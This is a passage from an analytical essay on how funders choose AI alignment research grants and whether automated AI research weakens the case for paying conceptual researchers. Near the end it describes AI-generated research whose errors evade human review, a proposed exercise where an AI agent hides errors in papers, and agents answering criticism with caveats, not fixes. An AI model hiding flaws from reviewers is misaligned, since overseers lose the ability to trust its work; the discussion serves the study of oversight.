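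AISI judged proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, likely practical use and the quality of the team. Reviewers from different schools can largely agree on whether a plan is feasible or a team has the right skills. They are most likely to disagree about relevance, for which AISI supplied its own standard. *Our priority research areas* lists questions by discipline, though applicants could propose others. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* explains that the institute deliberately concentrated on areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. A funder can thus choose its research directions openly and use a panel mainly to choose projects within them. The panel's disagreements then matter less, but the results depend more on the judgment of whoever wrote the list.

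AISI's announcement doesn't break down the funding between theory and experiments, but several grants clearly went to theory. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of rules, incentives and information to AI systems. Ben Van Roy won a grant for a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) reports an award to the economists Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak for work on misalignment and trust between people and AI systems. Other projects are more experimental. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system that separates proposing hypotheses from checking them, and physicists at Stanford are testing a more predictable way to train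 models.

All of these theorists work in established disciplines and hold university posts. An economist can judge a proposal about incentives by the standards of economics, even if nobody agrees about alignment. Funding people from other fields therefore brings in some of the missing standards along with new ideas. But they may choose the parts of alignment that already resemble their own subject. This approach is less helpful for someone who asks what an agent is and has no established discipline by which to judge the answer.

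AISI's rules also favoured defined projects in other ways. AISI wanted a well-defined problem, clear objectives and tangible outputs. It paid monthly in arrears against milestone reports, with an advance only in exceptional cases, which is hard on a self-employed person without savings. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended four to six months for projects that AISI funded directly, and six to 24 months for those in the wider fund. It also required applicants to be affiliated with a university, research body, non-profit or company, although the guide to applying also mentioned independent teams and researchers.

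These rules suit work that someone can plan. A theorist who discovered in the second month that the proposed definition doesn't make sense would have to persuade AISI that this was progress. Researchers also can't count on the project for continuing funding. AISI had planned a second round for the summer of 2026, but *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely this year, though AISI expects to run other academic grant programmes.

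Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) ran a larger call in early 2025. *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* announced plans to spend roughly $40 million over five months, and substantially more if the applications were good enough. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in all of 2024. Applicants to the 2025 call began with a 300-word expression of interest, due by 15 April.

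A 300-word form takes little time to write, so it may attract people who would never complete a long application. It works best when the reader already knows the problem, because the applicant can use all 300 words to describe a solution. The call named 21 research areas. Those under adversarial machine learning included jailbreaks, hidden backdoors, and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model so that nobody can easily recover it). In such areas, a reviewer can ask whether the proposed experiment would beat existing methods.

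Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) noted that many AI researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade, which gives a funder a reason to prefer quick results. Open Philanthropy has also funded theory. Its *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists a grant to the University of Texas at Austin for research on AI safety and computational complexity theory, the mathematical study of how much computation problems require. Here too, the theory belongs to an established discipline with its own referees.

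### Paying people for longer

A funder can judge people instead of projects and then leave them alone for several years. The funder still has to choose, but less often, and the researcher can change direction without asking permission.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared life scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with life scientists funded by the NIH. Hughes, a private funder, tolerates early failure. NIH grants had short review cycles, required applicants to promise results in advance, and made no allowance for failure at renewal. The study gave more weight to NIH scientists whose careers resembled those of the Hughes investigators, and compared how the two groups' work changed over time. It found that Hughes investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and that their research moved towards new topics.

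This study is the most encouraging evidence that patient funding produces new research directions, but it has two weaknesses here. Its statistical comparison can adjust only for differences that appear in the data, so it can't rule out that the institute picked scientists who were about to do well anyway. The investigators also had strong records before they were appointed. The study therefore supports Evan Hubinger's wish to give John Wentworth "a sort of tenure" more than it supports long grants to people with no finished work.

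The best way to fund newcomers depends largely on how well a funder can judge them after a year. Suppose a funder can pay for 100 person-years of work. Suppose also that a fifth of the applicants it accepts are good, and that a good researcher needs five uninterrupted years to finish anything valuable. The funder could give twenty people five years each. Or it could start with more people, review them every year, drop some, and use the money saved to fund others.

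| Invented scenario | People who start | Good researchers who complete five years |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year grants with no reviews | 20 | 4.0 |
| Yearly reviews that renew 80% of good and 80% of weak researchers | 30 | 2.4 |
| Yearly reviews that renew 80% of good and 50% of weak researchers | 45 | 3.7 |
| Yearly reviews that renew 80% of good and 20% of weak researchers | 60 | 4.9 |

Yearly reviews help only if they are quite accurate. Each one can drop a good researcher by mistake, and after four reviews only 41% of the good ones remain. Even a review that drops half of the weak researchers does slightly worse than no review at all. If a funder can't tell after one year who is doing well, yearly reviews mostly interrupt people. These problems are a better reason for long grants in a field without standards than any claim about creativity.

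The example leaves out how the length of funding affects researchers' behaviour, which could favour either side. Someone who expects a review in ten months may choose a safe problem, while someone with five guaranteed years may drift. The example also assumes that everything valuable takes five years. If good researchers produced something useful every year, dropping one of them would waste less.

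Long grants are uncommon in the cases described so far. MIRI received money for three years, but it is an institute. Vanessa Kosoy's grant covered half her stipend for two years. The Alignment Project recommended at most two years, and only four to six months for projects AISI funded directly. Four to six months would be far too short for someone looking for a new frame.

### Drawing lots

In a partial lottery, experts reject the weak applications and chance decides among the rest. *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications* (Pier et al., University of Wisconsin–Madison) recommends this system because the reviewers in its experiment did not agree. The experiment did not include a lottery, so it is evidence that reviewers disagree, but not that a lottery solves the problem.

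Chance already influences grant decisions. In Australian health research, 620 of 2,705 proposals won funding. Allowing for random differences between panel members' scores, 255 proposals would always have succeeded, 1,662 would never have, and 788 would have only sometimes. So 365 of the 620 winners, or 59%, owed their grants partly to luck. A partial lottery could fund the 255, reject the 1,662 and draw 365 winners from the remaining 788, giving each a 46% chance.

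Compared with a panel that ranks everything, the draw spares reviewers long arguments over differences they can't measure. It also stops them from breaking ties in favour of people they know. This matters most where paradigms are weak, if Pfeffer and colleagues are right. But the draw discards whatever information the ranking contained. In the NIH data, reviewers seem to distinguish best among the very strongest applications, so a funder should probably fund its clear favourites without a draw.

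A lottery also cannot improve on the pool it draws from. If 17% of the applications that pass the first check are good, then on average 17% of the winners will be good. Only the first check selects for quality, and in alignment it could reproduce the original disagreement. If sceptics of agent foundations ran it, they might reject every proposal in that area. The check should therefore test things that rival schools can agree on, such as whether the proofs are correct, whether the applicant knows the earlier work, and whether the applicant can do what they propose.

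Choosing grantees by lottery also turns a grant round into an experiment. People who win a draw do not differ systematically from people who lose it, so comparing the two groups later shows what the money achieved. When Nuño Sempere reviewed the Long-Term Future Fund's early grants, he could tell how many grantees did as well as expected, but not what they would have done without a grant.

The Alignment Project was in a good position to try this. AISI could have funded its 30 favourites among the 101 shortlisted proposals, rejected the ten that looked weakest, and drawn 30 winners from the other 61. It would have made the same number of grants, and evaluators could have compared the 30 winners with the 31 losers a few years later. With groups this small, the comparison would reveal only a large effect, because a single great success could dominate either group. Some losers would find money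 elsewhere. Several funders would learn more by pooling their draws over a few years. The evaluators would still have to decide which results were valuable, but they could do so without knowing who had won.

### Separate budgets

A donor can divide the money among several decision-makers and let each fund whatever they find convincing, without asking them to agree. An unusual proposal then needs one supporter rather than a majority. This suits a field of rival schools because each school's best ideas can reach a decision-maker who understands them.

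Suppose five deciders review the same 100 applications, of which 5 are good and unusual and 95 are weak. Each decider independently likes 30% of the good ones and 5% of the weak ones. If three of the five must approve, a good application has a 16% chance of being funded, so the fund will probably support about one good application and almost no weak ones. If any single decider can approve, a good application has an 83% chance, and the fund supports about 4 good applications but also 21 or 22 weak ones.

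Requiring a majority therefore avoids waste but misses most of the good work. Moving to separate budgets funds about 3.3 more good projects but takes about 25 more grants. Assuming the weak projects do no harm, that is worthwhile if a good project is worth more than about 7.4 times the cost of a grant. This condition isn't demanding for theory if its successes are rare but very large, as people who argue from the missing paradigm expect. Separate budgets are risky for projects that might make AI systems more dangerous, because the most careless of the five decides whether they are funded. A funder can combine separate budgets with a veto on harmful projects, whereas the Long-Term Future Fund lets any manager veto any grant.

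Several alignment funders use some version of this method. Manifund lets individual "regrantors" spend their own budgets, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on several part-time evaluators. The Alignment Project partly used it too, since each funder in its coalition could score proposals by its own criteria. The coalition includes governments, charities and AI companies. OpenAI or Microsoft might value a proposal that a government would pass over, but a company also has commercial reasons to prefer research it can use.

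The method works only if the people choosing grants judge independently. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, makes grants to academics and independent researchers with $12 million from Open Philanthropy. According to its page *Grantmaking*, it was considering only researchers nominated by experts with strong track records, because it lacked the capacity to evaluate more. It planned public calls, but had not opened them at the time. This moved some decisions away from Open Philanthropy's staff. But the nominating experts probably know many of the same people as other grantmakers, and a newcomer nobody had heard of could not apply.

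*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support (2026)* lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among FAR.AI's own principal supporters for 2025. An organisation with several backers can survive one of them losing interest, but it can also appear to have won several independent endorsements when the backers have partly relied on one another. In the invented example, if all five deciders followed the same adviser, a good application would be supported 30% of the time, the same chance it would have with only one of them.

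Grantmakers who decide separately would be easier to compare if each wrote down, before making a grant, what they expected it to produce and why the others disagreed. Oliver Habryka's later change of mind about Alex Turner's research was informative because he had recorded his earlier doubts. A donor could gradually move money towards grantmakers who back unpopular work that others come to value. But with five grantmakers and a success rate of a few percent, telling skill from luck would take many years.

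### Starting small

A funder who can't judge an idea may still be able to judge what someone does with it. The funder can give a small first grant and offer a larger one if the results are good. The Transformative AI Fund's small early grants suit this first step, and AISI applies the same principle within a single project by paying monthly against milestones. For theoretical work, it is hard to say beforehand what would count as good results.

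Formal results are the easiest to check. Specialists can confirm that a proof is correct and new. Proofs can also rule out approaches, for example by showing that no method of a certain kind can satisfy two requirements at once. But weak research directions also produce correct theorems. The reviewers of MIRI's papers could usually follow the mathematics and still not see why it mattered.

A prediction ties a theory to something outside it. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, for example, implies that AI models will probably use many of the same concepts as people. A prediction is most informative when it conflicts with rival theories and the theorist writes it down before the experiment. But much work on definitions produces no such prediction for years, and some never will.

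Recognition by a rival school is the strongest of the three kinds of evidence, because a sceptic has no loyalty to the idea, but it is also the slowest to arrive. This test follows from Thomas Kwa's reading of Kuhn. The invented figures below show how the three might compare for a funder who starts out thinking that an applicant has a 10% chance of being good.

| Evidence | Good researchers who obtain it | Weak researchers who obtain it | Chance of being good if it appears | Chance of being good if it doesn't |
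|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct and new formal result | 60% | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| A surprising prediction that succeeds | 30% | 5% | 40% | 8% |
| Recognition by a rival school | 20% | 1% | 69% | 8% |

If a rival school recognises the work, the funder should become far more confident that the researcher is good. Without recognition, the estimated chance falls only from 10% to 8%, since most good researchers would not have obtained it yet. A funder who required recognition for the first renewal would lose four out of five good researchers. It makes more sense to give a modest renewal for a sound formal result or an instructive failure, and a much larger or longer grant when a prediction succeeds or a sceptic changes their mind.

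An instructive failure needs a definition as well, or the term will be used to excuse any failure. A theorist could state at the start what would make them abandon the approach, such as a counterexample to a definition or a proof that two desired properties conflict. If that happens, another researcher can confirm it, and the funder can renew the grant for work on something else. The theorist then has less incentive to explore forever, because a definite conclusion, even a negative one, can lead to more funding. This doesn't help when ideas are too vague to fail, but a funder may reasonably keep grants for such work small.

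### How much agreement each method needs

Ranking by an expert panel depends most on a shared standard, because small differences in score decide who gets money. AISI publishes an agenda first, which reduces this dependence by letting the funder impose a standard, though it could be the wrong one. Renewals require people to agree on results, which is easier than agreeing on a proposal's promise because a rival can examine a finished proof or a failed prediction. A partial lottery requires agreement only on which applications are incompetent.

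Separate budgets and long grants do not require experts to agree, but they do require some individuals whose judgement is better than chance. If nobody's is, the choices will be random however the money is divided, and longer grants will only fund those choices for longer. The only benefit would then be fewer meetings and less paperwork, and a lottery would reduce both the most. The evidence from NIH and from Habryka's grants suggests that informed people do somewhat better than chance, at least for work close to what they know. A grantmaker could therefore ask specialists to reject incompetent applications, let several people with different views of alignment each choose among the rest, and reserve grants of several years for researchers who have convinced someone outside their own school of thought.

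## Does automated research strengthen or weaken the case for paying people to do conceptual work?

A multi-year grant is a poor investment if powerful AI arrives before the results can be used, or if an AI system could soon do the same research in a week. The first risk applies to slow projects of every kind, but automation affects some kinds of research more than others, so it could replace conceptual researchers or make them more important.

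### Less time to explore

Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that powerful AI arrives and makes unfinished alignment research useless. An experienced theorist who needs two years for a project has an 81% chance of finishing in time. A newcomer who needs five years to mature, as John Wentworth estimates, and then two years for the project has a 48% chance. If the yearly risk is 30%, the theorist's chance falls to 49% and the newcomer's to 8%. Short timelines therefore weaken the case for training new theorists much more than the case for paying existing ones, which is a problem for people who expect newcomers to supply the new frames.

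The example treats unfinished work as worthless, which is too harsh if AI systems can continue it. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argues that because human researchers are slow and scarce, they should aim for AI systems that safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, and then use those systems to do the rest, instead of trying to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. Under that plan, a theorist who spends two years turning a vague worry into a clear question has done useful work, even if an AI system later finds the answer.

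### The case for paying people to find the questions

AFFINE's organisers expect automation to make conceptual researchers more valuable. They argue that AI systems will improve fastest at "in-frame" research, where the problem is well specified and developers can easily reward good answers. They doubt these systems will properly handle the philosophical side of a preparadigmatic field, and they think it is very difficult to evaluate intellectual work you could not do yourself. If they are right, progress would depend on the people who understand the problem, so funders should train more of them.

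The organisers run a seminar for such people, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Their evidence about current systems is mostly personal experience. Their point about evaluation is too strong as a general rule, since checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, but it is more plausible for judging whether a question was worth asking.

Carlsmith gives a more precise reason to expect AI systems to take over conceptual research late. He sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. They can judge some work by a single number. In what he calls normal science, experiments or formal methods constrain the answer. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or attempts to formalise agency, people can only think about the work and argue. Einstein's theory of relativity was not conceptual research in this sense, because physicists could check it with mathematics and predictions.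 People have a good record of judging normal science, but philosophers still disagree about most of their large questions.

Carlsmith therefore wants to automate empirical alignment research first and use it to find better ways of evaluating conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data, then test whether physicists from other specialities can use the system to reproduce them. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build the first safe automated researchers without major conceptual advances, but he expects them to matter before anyone can build safe superintelligence. He repeats in a later essay, *Building AIs that do human like philosophy*, that alignment may need a lot of conceptual research.

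A funder who accepts this plan might pay for experiments now and leave most conceptual work to machines. But Carlsmith also warns that automation could fail for lack of data, because alignment is a young field with few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback. People who do conceptual research now would add to both.

The plan also assumes that researchers can separate empirical work from conceptual work. A commenter on the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* described finding very different numbers for how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain neurotransmitters. The commenter attributed the difference to a false assumption behind one of the measurements, which nobody would notice without conceptual work. Someone who trusted only data might have decided instead that the answer depends on how you measure it. If alignment experiments contain similar mistakes, automating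 them first could produce many results with the same error.

### Problems with a score

The best evidence for automated research comes from problems where people have already defined success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known failures to fix, including deception and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes, and checked the model's scores on several benchmarks. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

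Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because people could not test and revise their ideas, while each winning method was the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a person. Five agents could work for two days for $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours, though this excludes the computing needed to train the models.

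The experiment also gives some evidence about whether human direction and a variety of ideas are worth paying for. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. Runs that explored a wider range of methods did not score higher either. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic technique, and their scores kept rising. When the researchers accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, benchmark scores were at least as good, but in simulated conversations, behaviour was much better on one failure and worse on another. The argument for funding many different directions looks fairly weak when a problem has a good benchmark.

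However, people chose the ten failures and built the tests for that benchmark. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is new or too rare to have a benchmark, so someone first has to notice the failure and work out how to measure it. The researchers hope to automate some of this too, for example by training a model on the failures of earlier AI systems to predict those of the next one. That might work for failures that resemble past ones, but it would be less reliable for a danger that nobody knows how to describe.

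### Problems with a proof

Mathematicians judge research by proof, so an AI system can make progress on a mathematical problem without a benchmark. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 problems. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. People seem to have contributed little after choosing the problems, since nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt, according to a report cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

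OpenAI chose which results to publish. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Even if many of the results without a Lean version turn out to be wrong, alignment theorists who mainly prove theorems now compete with inexpensive AI. MIRI's problems about logical uncertainty, for example, became ordinary mathematical problems once someone had stated them precisely.

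The manuscripts are much weaker evidence that AI systems can pose good problems. OpenAI's most famous result, from September, concerned a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute posed the problem in 2000, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Scientific American reports that two mathematicians originally developed the approach the AI used. Solving an old problem can require a new concept, so some of the manuscripts may contain valuable new concepts. But Lean can't identify them, because it checks only whether a conclusion follows from its premises, not whether the result is new or important.

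If proofs become easy to produce, mathematicians will spend more time on other questions. In The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, Terence Tao warns that results may arrive faster than people can review them. He thinks mathematicians will still have to decide which results matter and what goals research should pursue. The independent mathematicians who advised OpenAI want funding for people to understand the new results and absorb them into the field, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026). Deciding what matters will be harder in alignment, where researchers do not agree on what the central problem is.

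### A question without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that had no benchmark or proof to settle them. They gave each agent the central question of an unpublished paper written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, along with six days and $3,000 in model fees. The two agents completed all the engineering, but the original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

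Both agents began with hypotheses much like the authors' own, then dropped the most ambitious ones after weak tests on small datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. An AI reviewer repeatedly told the agents that their papers were not good enough, and they responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same failures.

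The two main experiments used Claude Opus 4.8, which had done so well on Chen and colleagues' scored problems but failed on these two, which had no score. AFFINE's organisers would predict this result. But the tasks differed in other ways too, and two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the same questions in their own way.

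Even in this experiment, the researchers supplied the questions, so the agents did not have to pose a new problem. The results may also go out of date quickly. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, and most of the collaborators they surveyed beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. People who study AI agents can be wrong about what current systems find hard, so a funder should not base a five-year programme on the assumption that AI will remain bad at open-ended research.

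### Would anyone notice?

Even if AI systems cannot do good conceptual work today, people may not notice when they can. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues is only weak evidence that they would notice. Its human reviewers had spent months on the same questions, and both papers they reviewed were bad, so the experiment did not test whether they would recognise a good paper that took an unfamiliar approach. For the same reason, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the AI agents' self-reviews detected poor quality or would have rejected any paper.

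Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that mistakes in AI-generated alignment research will be harder for people to spot than mistakes in human research. If developers train a system to win human approval, the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that people miss. AI systems also make errors that a person probably wouldn't, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Ten papers by copies of one model may depend on the same false assumption, so a reader who treats them as independent evidence will be too confident.

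Bowkis and colleagues compare human researchers in a later stage of automation to a funding body that evaluates the results of its grants. People who supervise automated conceptual research would therefore find it hard to judge, as grantmakers already do, and would have far more of it to read.

AI also makes it harder to judge researchers. In the earlier invented example, a new and correct formal result raised an applicant's chance of being good from 10% to 25%. Suppose that with AI help, 95% of good researchers and 80% of weak ones can obtain such a result. The result would then raise that chance to only about 12%. Praise from a rival school may also become less informative if AI helps weak researchers write persuasively. A successful prediction is harder to fake, because the outcome does not depend on how well anyone argued for it.

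Paying more people to do conceptual work would help only if doing the work makes them better at judging it. AFFINE's organisers assume that it does, but MIRI's reviewers disagreed about the importance of proofs they understood. They would probably have disagreed just as much if a machine had written the proofs. Similarly, someone sceptical of agent foundations has no more reason to accept a theory of agency from a machine than from a person.

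A funder could test the judges directly. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team gets an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with AI assistance. If people experienced in conceptual work found more of the errors than experimenters did, a funder would have a good reason to pay them as reviewers. But the exercise would not show whether they could recognise a good new frame, or what insights the AI had failed to produce. Someone in the discussion of Carlsmith's essay asked how anyone could tell whether a system trained to produce verifiable insights was constantly missing others.
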